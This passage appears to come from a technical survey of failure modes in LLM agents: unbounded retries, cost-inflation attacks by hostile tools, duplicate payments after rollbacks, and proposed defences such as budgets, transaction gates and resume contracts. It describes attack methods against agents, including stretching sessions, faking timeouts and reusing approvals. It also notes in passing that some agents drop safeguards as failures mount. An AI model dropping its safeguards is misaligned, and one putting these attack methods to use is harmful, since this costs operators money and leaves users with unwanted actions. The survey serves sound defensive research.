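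Researchers scanned 6,549 open-source Python projects built on eight frameworks. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 filtered to 74 findings. Two of the researchers then read the code for each finding and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. Seventeen of the loops were retries without a limit. Most of the others involved agents that could call tools or talk to each other indefinitely.

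A limit on model calls doesn't stop a retry loop if each retry resets the count. Suppose a writing agent may make at most ten model calls, and a separate reviewer rejects bad drafts and restarts the agent with its counter at zero. Each run stays within the limit, but the cycle of writing and rejection can go on forever. The developer needs a second limit on rejections, or one limit on the whole cycle.

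Other loops stop only when a condition is met, which may never happen. In one project, the program kept asking a model for a plan until it could parse the answer, so the loop would continue for as long as the answers were malformed. Even when every loop has a working limit, the attempts can multiply, because components often retry independently. If three nested components each allow three attempts, a single request can lead to 27.

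Of the scanner's 74 findings, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops with limits that were hard to recognise, such as a framework's default maximum of three rounds. It is unknown how many loops the scanner missed. Hou and colleagues found seven by checking the results of two other methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate. They did not search the other 6,285 projects for missed loops, so the 47 affected projects can't be used to estimate how common the flaw is. The GPT-5.5 filter was also inconsistent and kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs.

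The researchers confirmed these flaws by reading the code and report no attacks that used them. To exploit one, an outsider would still need a way to keep the failure going.

### What a hostile tool can add to the bill

Two studies measured how much an attacker can add to an agent's costs by controlling a tool the agent uses. Their figures cover prolonged sessions in general, not only retries after errors.

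*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 464 requests from two benchmarks. The agent was simulated, and its tools returned prepared answers. The attack multiplied the average output per request by between 66 and 658, depending on the model and benchmark. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The multiples are high partly because each request needed only one tool and very little text.

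The agents still usually gave the right answer. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 answered 96.2% of requests correctly under attack and 98.1% without it, so a user who looked only at the answers would probably notice nothing. Each model response stayed within a limit of 16,384 tokens, but that limit didn't restrict the number of responses. Caps on a whole session did limit the total cost, though the attack could still waste most of what they allowed.

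Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions across six model families and divided each session's total input by the input of its first call. The highest ratio was 14,293. This figure overstates the attack's effect, since any session with more than one call has a ratio above 1, and the highest ratio without an attack was 209. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 and the median one cost 72 cents, while the most expensive ordinary session cost 2.5 cents.

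Most of the extra cost seems to have come from longer sessions. When the researchers compared attacked and ordinary sessions of four turns each, the attacked sessions cost at most 1.31 times as much, and with one provider, sessions under one type of attack cost slightly less than ordinary ones. A loss of a few dollars per session could still become large for a company that runs thousands of sessions.

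### A budget that retries cannot renew

A simple spending cap has a weakness if the agent can restart a task and receive a new allowance. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a system that grants each part of a task one budget and never renews it. For the invoice task, it would work as follows:

1. **Fix the subtasks.** A control program outside the agent lists the subtasks, such as verifying the invoice, paying it and recording the payment. The agent can change how it does each one, but can't add or rename a subtask to get more money.
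2. **Grant one budget.** When a subtask becomes available, it receives *B* = 1.02 × max(*Ŷ*, *q*) tokens, rounded up. *Ŷ* is an estimate of what the subtask needs, set towards the high end of normal runs, and *q* is the most that its first model call could use.
3. **Reserve before spending.** Before each model call, a gateway sets aside the most that the call could use. Afterwards, it deducts the actual use and returns the rest.
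4. **Verify progress.** The control program opens the next subtask only after checking the application's own records. The agent's claim to have finished is not enough.
5. **Limit recovery.** If a subtask runs out of tokens or keeps failing, normal work stops. The agent may continue with tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the total. All the subtasks share this pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts.

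With a total budget of 100,000 tokens, the recovery pool would hold 10,000. If verification used 7,000 of these, payment and recording would share the remaining 3,000. Neither a successful recovery nor a restart refills the pool.

The accounting follows the equation

*H* = *S* + *R* + *A*(subtasks) + *A*(unassigned) + *A*(recovery).

*H* is the total budget, *S* is what the agent has spent, and *R* is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The three *A* terms are the tokens left in the subtasks' budgets, in the unassigned funds and in the recovery pool. Tokens can move between these accounts only under the rules above, so a retry cannot create new tokens.

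Reserving tokens first also prevents several agents from spending the same money. If two agents check a shared budget at the same moment, each may find enough for its own call even though there isn't enough for both. In Khan's tests, agents using a shared counter overspent in all 30 trials without a lock and never overspent with a proper one.

The guarantee depends on the provider enforcing the maximum length of each response. Khan warns that some reasoning models also incur charges for hidden reasoning that this maximum does not cover. A call could then cost more than the gateway had reserved. Chen and colleagues' system would stop the run when it detected the excess, but the provider would already have charged for it.

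### Token use and task success

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly customer service work for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. The agents they compared had the same list of subtasks, but only one had the budgets and other controls. The results below are for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest level of each attack:

| Condition | Tokens per task, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
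|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 and 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 and 207,200 | 43% and 48% |
| Up to four additions of useless text to the conversation | 274,700 and 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |

The defence saved 77% of tokens when a tool returned an enormous result, but only 5.1% when the attack caused retries. The retry test left little to save because the false timeouts raised the undefended agent's token use by only 22%. They had a much larger effect on its success rate, which fell from 76% to 43%. A fixed budget should help most against loops that run for hundreds of attempts, but the tests did not include any.

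The defended agent's five-point advantage under false timeouts amounts to about six tasks. The other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did not show this advantage and completed fewer tasks with the defence at the highest error level. When useless text built up in the conversation, Qwen's success rate was 14 points lower with the defence than without it.

Across all levels of the false-timeout attack, Qwen completed 55% of tasks with the recovery pool and 31% without it, and used only about a third of the pool's tokens.

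Chen and colleagues aim to avoid false interruptions but do not report how often they occur. Without an attack, overall success did not fall for either model when the defence was used. This is reassuring but incomplete evidence, because a task that the system wrongly interrupted and then recovered would count as a success. Within that overall figure, Qwen's success rate with the defence was 5 percentage points lower on retail tasks and 3 points lower on telecom tasks, but higher on airline and banking tasks.

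### How many retries to allow

Agents need retries to complete long tasks reliably. *Why Retrying Fails* cites a survey by Datadog, a monitoring company, in which 5% of model calls returned an error. If errors at that rate were independent, an agent with no retries would complete a 50-call task only 8% of the time. One retry per call would raise this to 88%, and two would raise it to 99%, so further retries would add almost nothing.

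An attacker who can make every attempt fail can trigger every retry the agent is allowed, including those that ordinary faults would rarely need. In a task of 50 calls, a limit of five retries per call would allow 250 extra calls. A shared pool of ten retries would allow only ten, and ordinary errors would exhaust it in fewer than one task in a thousand. A shared pool is therefore much better than a generous limit on each step.

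The calculation is too optimistic for real outages, in which one failure makes the next more likely. Ten quick retries may all fail during a two-minute outage. Waiting longer between attempts helps and uses no extra tokens, though the task takes longer. An attacker could use up the pool early so that the next ordinary fault ends the task. The budget would still limit the bill, but the work wouldn't get done. Some agents also drop safeguards as failures mount.

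Strict limits can also stop legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls, it interrupted all 60 runs of legitimate workflows with 8 to 12 steps. They then applied the limit only when the conversation was growing suspiciously, which removed these interruptions, although a separate spending limit of $0.10 still stopped seven of the runs. Together with their other limits, the new rule still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, they had used the same 60 runs to design the rule, so it might do worse on new workflows.

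In another test, agents with a fixed $0.10 limit completed 13 of 24 long tasks. The limit stopped nine other tasks after agents had passed nine of ten milestones. When the system could release up to $0.16 as it verified progress, agents completed 22. Releasing money for verified progress is sensible, but the larger budget could explain some or all of the improvement.

### One retry can still act twice

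Token budgets do little to prevent repeated external effects. A single retry uses very few tokens, but it can send a second message or create a duplicate payment. A loop with no limit could do this many times. It could also use up an outside service's request quota, a risk that Hou and colleagues identified in five of their 68 loops.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) allowed agents only one retry per action. The agents either activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message, or recorded an invoice. The simulated services sometimes timed out after acting, returned old data or completed only part of a request. Agents that retried without checking the service first repeated an action in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and how often faults occurred. Checking first and attaching an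 idempotency key reduced this to between 0% and 20%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the first group had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out the key. The key also included a rounded timestamp, so a retry in the next time period would get a different key.

In a smaller test on the customer task, they separated checking from retrying:

| Method after an uncertain result | Tasks completed | Runs with a repeated action |
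|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, but never retry | About 80% | About 20% |
| Check, then retry if the action seems not to have happened | About 72% | About 28% |

The last two methods performed about equally well, so the second attempt added little in this test. A second attempt would matter more if requests often failed before the service acted.

Models are inconsistent about when to retry. Liu and colleagues gave models a choice of actions after a timeout, without making clear whether checking the service would give a reliable answer. Two models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the retry option came first in the list. This is a good reason to let ordinary program code decide when to retry.

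Before that code clears failed attempts from the conversation to save tokens, it should record any unfinished actions elsewhere. Otherwise, clearing them could erase the only sign that a payment may have gone through, as a rollback can.

During recovery, Chen and colleagues' system retries an unfinished action only if the application's records confirm that the action did not happen. If the outcome remains unknown, the system does not repeat the action, even if tokens remain in the pool. Their experiments did not test this rule against hidden effects, because the false timeouts stopped each request before it reached the tool.

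## Proposed designs for safe recovery

An agent that never repeats an action whose outcome is unknown will not pay twice, but it may leave a supplier unpaid. Researchers have proposed several designs that aim to avoid both mistakes. The 500-dollar transfer to Bob is a useful test of each.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, the agent crashes while asking Bob's service for a receipt, after the bank has confirmed the payment. Recovery is harder if the agent crashes before the bank's confirmation arrives, because nothing on the agent's side shows whether the payment went through.

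### Returning the first result

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a defence that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. For the transfer, it would record the tool, the amount, the payee, the reference and the bank's reply, along with the conversation and branch the call came from. The log is separate from the agent's state, so rolling back the agent does not erase it.

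After a restore, a second language model compares each new irreversible call with the log. It ignores details that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers, and compares those that reflect what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and payee. If the agent again tries to send Bob 500 dollars, ACRFence returns the bank's original reply without contacting the bank. If the agent tries to pay someone else, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit fork, which is a new branch with its own identifier.

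This needs no changes to the agent framework, and the bank does not have to support idempotency keys. But every payment has to pass through ACRFence, and the log must contain a reply for it to return. In the harder version there is no reply, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain what ACRFence would do.

The model can also get the comparison wrong in either direction. If it treats a retry as a new payment, ACRFence prompts the user to approve a fork, and a user who approves pays Bob twice. If it treats a new payment as a retry, the agent gets an old receipt and reports success, although the payee has received nothing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could make mistakes and that attackers could try to fool it. They have not evaluated an implementation, so there are no error rates for either mistake.

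ACRFence's protection against the reuse of spent approvals is weaker. When a restored agent is about to reuse a credential, ACRFence warns the agent before the call. The warning may help an honest agent, but in the data deletion example a dishonest employee gives the agent its instructions. The approval service still needs its own record of used tokens.

### Refusing to go back too far

ACRFence allows the rollback and checks the calls that follow. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the rollback before it happens. In its example, one part of a scheduling task proposes meeting times and another sends invitations for one of them. The system then detects that the first part used an outdated calendar. It can roll that part back and rerun it, but the guests already have invitations for a time that the new run may not propose.

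DART divides a task into subtasks and allows a restore point only if it meets five conditions:

1. The system can identify exactly which subtask failed.
2. The restore point is a stable checkpoint of that subtask, from its start or from a reviewed point where its work so far is complete.
3. Going back repeats only that subtask's work.
4. No later subtask has already committed work that depends on the output being undone.
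5. The developer's policy allows a rollback past any external effects since that point.

DART restores the latest checkpoint that meets all five conditions. If none does, it refuses the local rollback and reruns the whole task.

In the transfer example, the developer would write a policy that forbids going back past a payment. If the receipt request is its own subtask, DART returns to the start of that subtask, where the agent still has a record of the payment. If the payment and receipt belong to one subtask with no checkpoint between them, DART has no permitted restore point. Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as safe but wasteful, but here it would send Bob another 500 dollars unless the bank detected the duplicate. A payment system should therefore stop and ask for help.

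They tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which later work depended on the part that failed:

| Task | Actions repeated with DART | Actions repeated when rerunning everything | Returning to the start of the failed subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1 | 18 | Failed |
| Scheduling | 1 | 29 | Failed |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 16.5 | Failed |

DART and the full rerun completed every task in this comparison. Another local method, which returned to a fixed earlier stage and repeated four or five actions, also completed the navigation and diagnosis tasks. The tests therefore show that the choice of restore point matters, but that a simpler local rollback can also succeed. In a similar comparison, LangGraph's checkpoint restore failed the scheduling case but succeeded in navigation.

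Yang and colleagues also audited 47 recovery decisions. DART allowed 35 rollbacks, none unsafe, and blocked 12, all correctly. It blocked seven because of external effects and five because later work depended on the failed step. Even if the 35 allowed rollbacks were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe ones could be as high as 10%.

The results also depend on people having reviewed the boundaries, inputs, outputs and effects of each type of subtask in advance. DART responds only to visible failures, such as errors and timeouts. DART therefore suits a fixed invoice workflow much better than an agent that invents its own steps.

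### Holding the payment back

Another approach is to delay the payment until the system has confirmed that the rest of the work can go ahead. Databases do something similar with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect (commit) or none do (abort). An agent can't include a bank and an email service in one database transaction, but its software can control when the agent contacts them.

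Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, put an adapter in front of each tool to classify its effects:

| Type of effect | Example | When the tool acts | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Immediately | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | Local file change | At commit | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | At commit | Atomix never sends it |
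| Repeatable with a key | Payment service that honours idempotency keys | Immediately | Atomix has no custom undo action |

When the agent requests an irreversible action, Atomix holds the request and tells the agent that it is in a queue. Once the agent has finished the group of actions, the surrounding software seals the transaction so that nothing can join it. Atomix then waits for earlier work on the same resources. Each transaction *T* has a place in the order, *e*(*T*), and each resource *r* has a marker, *frontier*(*r*), which moves forward as earlier work finishes. The transaction can commit only when

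*frontier*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it read or will change.

Atomix also aborts a transaction if another transaction has changed something it read. For example, this prevents two agents from acting on the same outdated order.

If Atomix is holding the transfer when Bob's service sends its malformed reply, the transaction aborts and no money moves. However, an honest service can't issue a receipt for a payment that hasn't happened, so the developer would have to commit the payment first and request the receipt in a second transaction. A failed receipt request would then abort only the second transaction.

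The harder case remains, in which the system crashes after the bank acts but before Atomix records the payment. Atomix relies on idempotency keys and a lasting record of completed effects to prevent a second payment. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this crash protection only with unit tests on a single process, and do not claim that it guarantees one payment after every crash. Some of their example adapters also build the key from the transaction's place in the order, which changes on a retry, so a payment adapter would need a key that stays the same.

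### How well the gate worked

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with messages that should not have gone out because the transaction later failed. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes, including tool failures, timeouts and outdated information:

| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Undoing completed actions afterwards | 400 |
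| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the message classified wrongly | 300 |

Atomix sent no unwanted messages and delivered all 500 that should have gone out, so it did not simply block everything. Two older methods also sent no unwanted messages, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies the tools.

These figures leave out cases where the outside service acted before the adapter had recorded the call, which are close to the harder version of Bob's payment. A separate test on 30 simulated retail tasks is more relevant because some tool calls took effect but returned an error. The researchers counted a task as successful only if it left no duplicates or other unwanted effects. Atomix completed 19 of the 30 tasks, restoring a checkpoint completed 17, and the six other methods completed between 6 and 13. The results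 of this test therefore favour Atomix over most of the alternatives, but only slightly over ordinary checkpoint recovery.

### Why a correction cannot unsend a message

Atomix compensates for reversible actions that have already happened by taking new actions that counteract them, such as cancelling a reservation or refunding a charge. If a trip falls through, Atomix compensates in reverse order, cancelling later bookings before the ones they depended on.

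A rollback restores an earlier version of the agent's state, while compensation takes a new action in the outside world to offset an earlier one, such as cancelling a hotel reservation. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people may have seen the reservation before it was cancelled. An agent that emails the wrong account number can send a correction, but the recipient may already have paid that account or forwarded the message. If the email contained confidential information, a correction does almost nothing to undo the disclosure.

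After a duplicate bank transfer, the agent can ask Bob to return the extra 500 dollars, but Bob arranged the double payment and has no reason to agree. Compensation also requires someone to know that the first action happened. The compensating action can itself fail or run twice, so a refund needs its own record and idempotency key.

Holding several irreversible actions until commit does not ensure that either all of them happen or none do. If Atomix sends a payment and then cannot send the accompanying email, the payment remains. Mohammadi and colleagues record this as a partial commit and report which actions went out. Preventing it would require the bank and the email service to share a commit procedure, which ordinary services don't support.

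### Checking the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar delay to check how the steps of a task fit together. For example, an agent might read an error log containing a secret key, summarise the log and send the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could reveal the key.

Cordon makes file changes in a temporary copy and puts external actions in an outbox. It also tracks which earlier results influenced each change or message. At the end, it checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the external actions. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels anything still in the outbox.

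The entry for Bob's payment would contain the destination, the amount, the approval status, an idempotency key and whether Cordon had sent it. If Bob's service failed while the entry was still waiting, Cordon could cancel the payment. As with Atomix, a genuine receipt would be available only after the payment.

If Cordon crashed after marking the payment as sent, recovery would not send it again without evidence that the first attempt had failed. If the outcome remained unclear, a person would have to review the payment. This would keep Bob from collecting twice, though an honest supplier whose payment never arrived might have to wait for it. If Cordon crashed after contacting the bank but before marking the payment as sent, only the idempotency key would prevent a repeat, so the bank would have to honour it.

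Cordon's rules also tie each approval to one transaction, action, destination and time period. An approval from a restored conversation should therefore not work for a different payment, but the experiments did not include an attempt to reuse one.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows involving risks such as leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. The unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45, existing types of defence stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop unfamiliar attacks. In all 15 rollback trials, Cordon restored the files correctly and the task could continue, but none of these trials involved a crash after a payment.

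Holding messages in an outbox can be a problem because an agent often needs one service's answer before it can choose the next step, and a service can't answer a message that is still in the outbox. Developers therefore have to divide long tasks into smaller transactions, and each one adds another point where a crash can occur between an action and its record.

### What a framework should promise on resuming

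The designs above add protection around the framework's recovery feature. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out what the feature itself should guarantee. The contract has six main properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the last saved state, not from the original inputs |
| Effect exactly-once | An action happens at most once on a branch, despite pauses, crashes and restores |
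| Fork determinism | A different answer on a new branch leads to the result for that answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that breaks its own format |
| Consume-once | Only one response can use up a pause for approval, and a stray repeat has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved records always lead to the same choice of steps to rerun |

There is also a requirement that work can eventually finish. Without it, a framework could satisfy all six properties by refusing to resume anything.

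Khan wrote a mathematical model of a framework that follows the contract and used proof software to show that the framework always has all six properties. The proof covers workflows of any size that fit the model's assumptions. In the model, tasks run in order, each task has one external effect, and one task waits for a person's answer. The proof does not cover LangGraph or any other existing framework.

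The model assumes that an action and the record of it happen in the same step, so a crash can't come between them. This assumption matters a great deal for Bob's payment because a real framework and a real bank keep separate records. Khan leaves this case to an idempotency key and writes that the contract governs the framework's recovery system, "not the payment processor". If the framework followed the contract and had saved the bank's reply, it would continue from there after the receipt failure. If the reply never arrived, the bank would still have to recognise the key.

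Another proof covers a framework that receives the same answer to an approval request twice. The second answer could be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request to try the action on a new branch (a fork). If the two messages are identical, no program can handle both cases correctly every time, so the request has to carry a marker that distinguishes a retry from a fork. This also limits ACRFence, because even a perfect language model could not tell a retry from an intended second payment if nothing in the request or its context distinguished them.

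The contract allows an action to happen once on each branch a user requests, so it does not stop the employee in the deletion example, who could deliberately open a new branch after the approval.

### Five frameworks against the contract

Khan tested five frameworks, mostly with simple programs in place of a language model so that the results would be repeatable:

| Framework | Main result |
|---|---|
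| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Reran finished work after a crash, ignored a changed answer to an approval, and saved invalid state without warning |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Reran finished steps after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation said it would not |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Reran earlier code with one method of pausing, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
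| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed on the three properties tested |

The LangGraph result weakens the case for one of the repairs to the invoice workflow, giving the payment its own task. When Khan killed the process at different points in a two-task workflow, LangGraph reran completed work in all four cases where the workflow was unfinished. A separate task may therefore protect against a failed receipt but not against a crash of the whole program.

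In CrewAI, the restored state looked correct even though an action had happened twice. The framework had rebuilt its own counter from the beginning, and only a record kept outside the framework showed the duplicate.

When 16 processes answered one approval at the same time, LangGraph also repeated the approved action 16 times, in all ten runs with both databases tested. Khan's add-on, REMIT, has an optional check in the shared database that lets one process continue and refuses the others. With this check and two processes, the action happened exactly once in all ten runs on each database. REMIT also fixed the ignored answers and rejected invalid checkpoints, but these repairs do not cover the work that LangGraph reran after a crash.

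Khan also tested DBOS, a system designed for workflows that survive crashes, and it passed every case. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to act on an approval, but the extra time is small compared with the minutes a person may already have spent deciding.

### Restoring files and conversation together

A framework can keep its own records correctly and still restore a conversation that doesn't match the project files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving both before each decision the model makes. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the conversation and files from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

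This would prevent an agent from remembering that tests passed when it has the files from before the fix. It would also help in the Hermes case, because a rollback that restored the infected files would also remove the later scan result from the conversation. However, the agent's note could bring that result back if the agent wrote that the project was clean without naming the version. A note could also carry over a malicious instruction that the agent had read on the abandoned path.

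Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks they built. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without notes from earlier attempts | 51.2% |

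Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not rewinding at all. This is good evidence that mismatched state harms ordinary work, though none of the tasks involved an attacker. After each attempt in the benchmark, the agent also received feedback on which requirement it had failed. An agent without that feedback might not know when to rewind.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. Running programs, databases and files elsewhere may still not match the conversation, and the model can still make different choices when it continues. AgentRewind also does not undo network requests or changes at outside services.

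If the agent returned to a checkpoint before Bob's payment, it would lose the bank's reply from the conversation and any record of the payment in the workspace. AgentRewind does not repeat actions from before the chosen checkpoint, but the payment came after it, so the agent could still pay again. The agent's note might mention the payment, but a note written by a model is much less reliable than a key that the bank recognises.

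### Coverage and evidence

Facts that change outside the agent's control get the least attention in these designs. Atomix can detect a change made by another transaction that it manages, but not one made elsewhere, such as a supplier changing an account number. It lets developers add their own check just before commit. Cordon and the live version of ARGUS check current permissions at that point, but a valid permission doesn't show that an account number is still correct.

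In the table, "tested" means the researchers tried the protection in an experiment, and "argued" means the protection follows from the design but they reported no such experiment. None of the studies reports testing its defence against the 500-dollar attack itself.

| Design | Repeated effects | Spent approvals | Mismatched state | Stale outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRFence | Argued: returns the first result | Argued: warns the agent about used credentials | Not covered | Not covered |
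| DART | Tested: blocks some rollbacks past effects, but a full rerun can repeat them | Not covered | Tested: protects later work that depends on the failed step | Not covered |
| Atomix | Tested for lost replies; crash protection has only unit tests | Not covered | Tested for records that several agents share | Tested for changes made through Atomix; argued for checks that developers add |
| Cordon | Argued: does not resend a payment without evidence that it failed | Argued: ties approval to one action and destination | Tested for local files | Argued for current permissions only |
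| Resume contract and REMIT | Proved in the model; a real payment still needs a key | Tested for simultaneous answers; allows reuse on a new branch | Proved for the model's own state | Not covered |
| AgentRewind | Not covered | Not covered | Tested for conversation and workspace files | Not covered |
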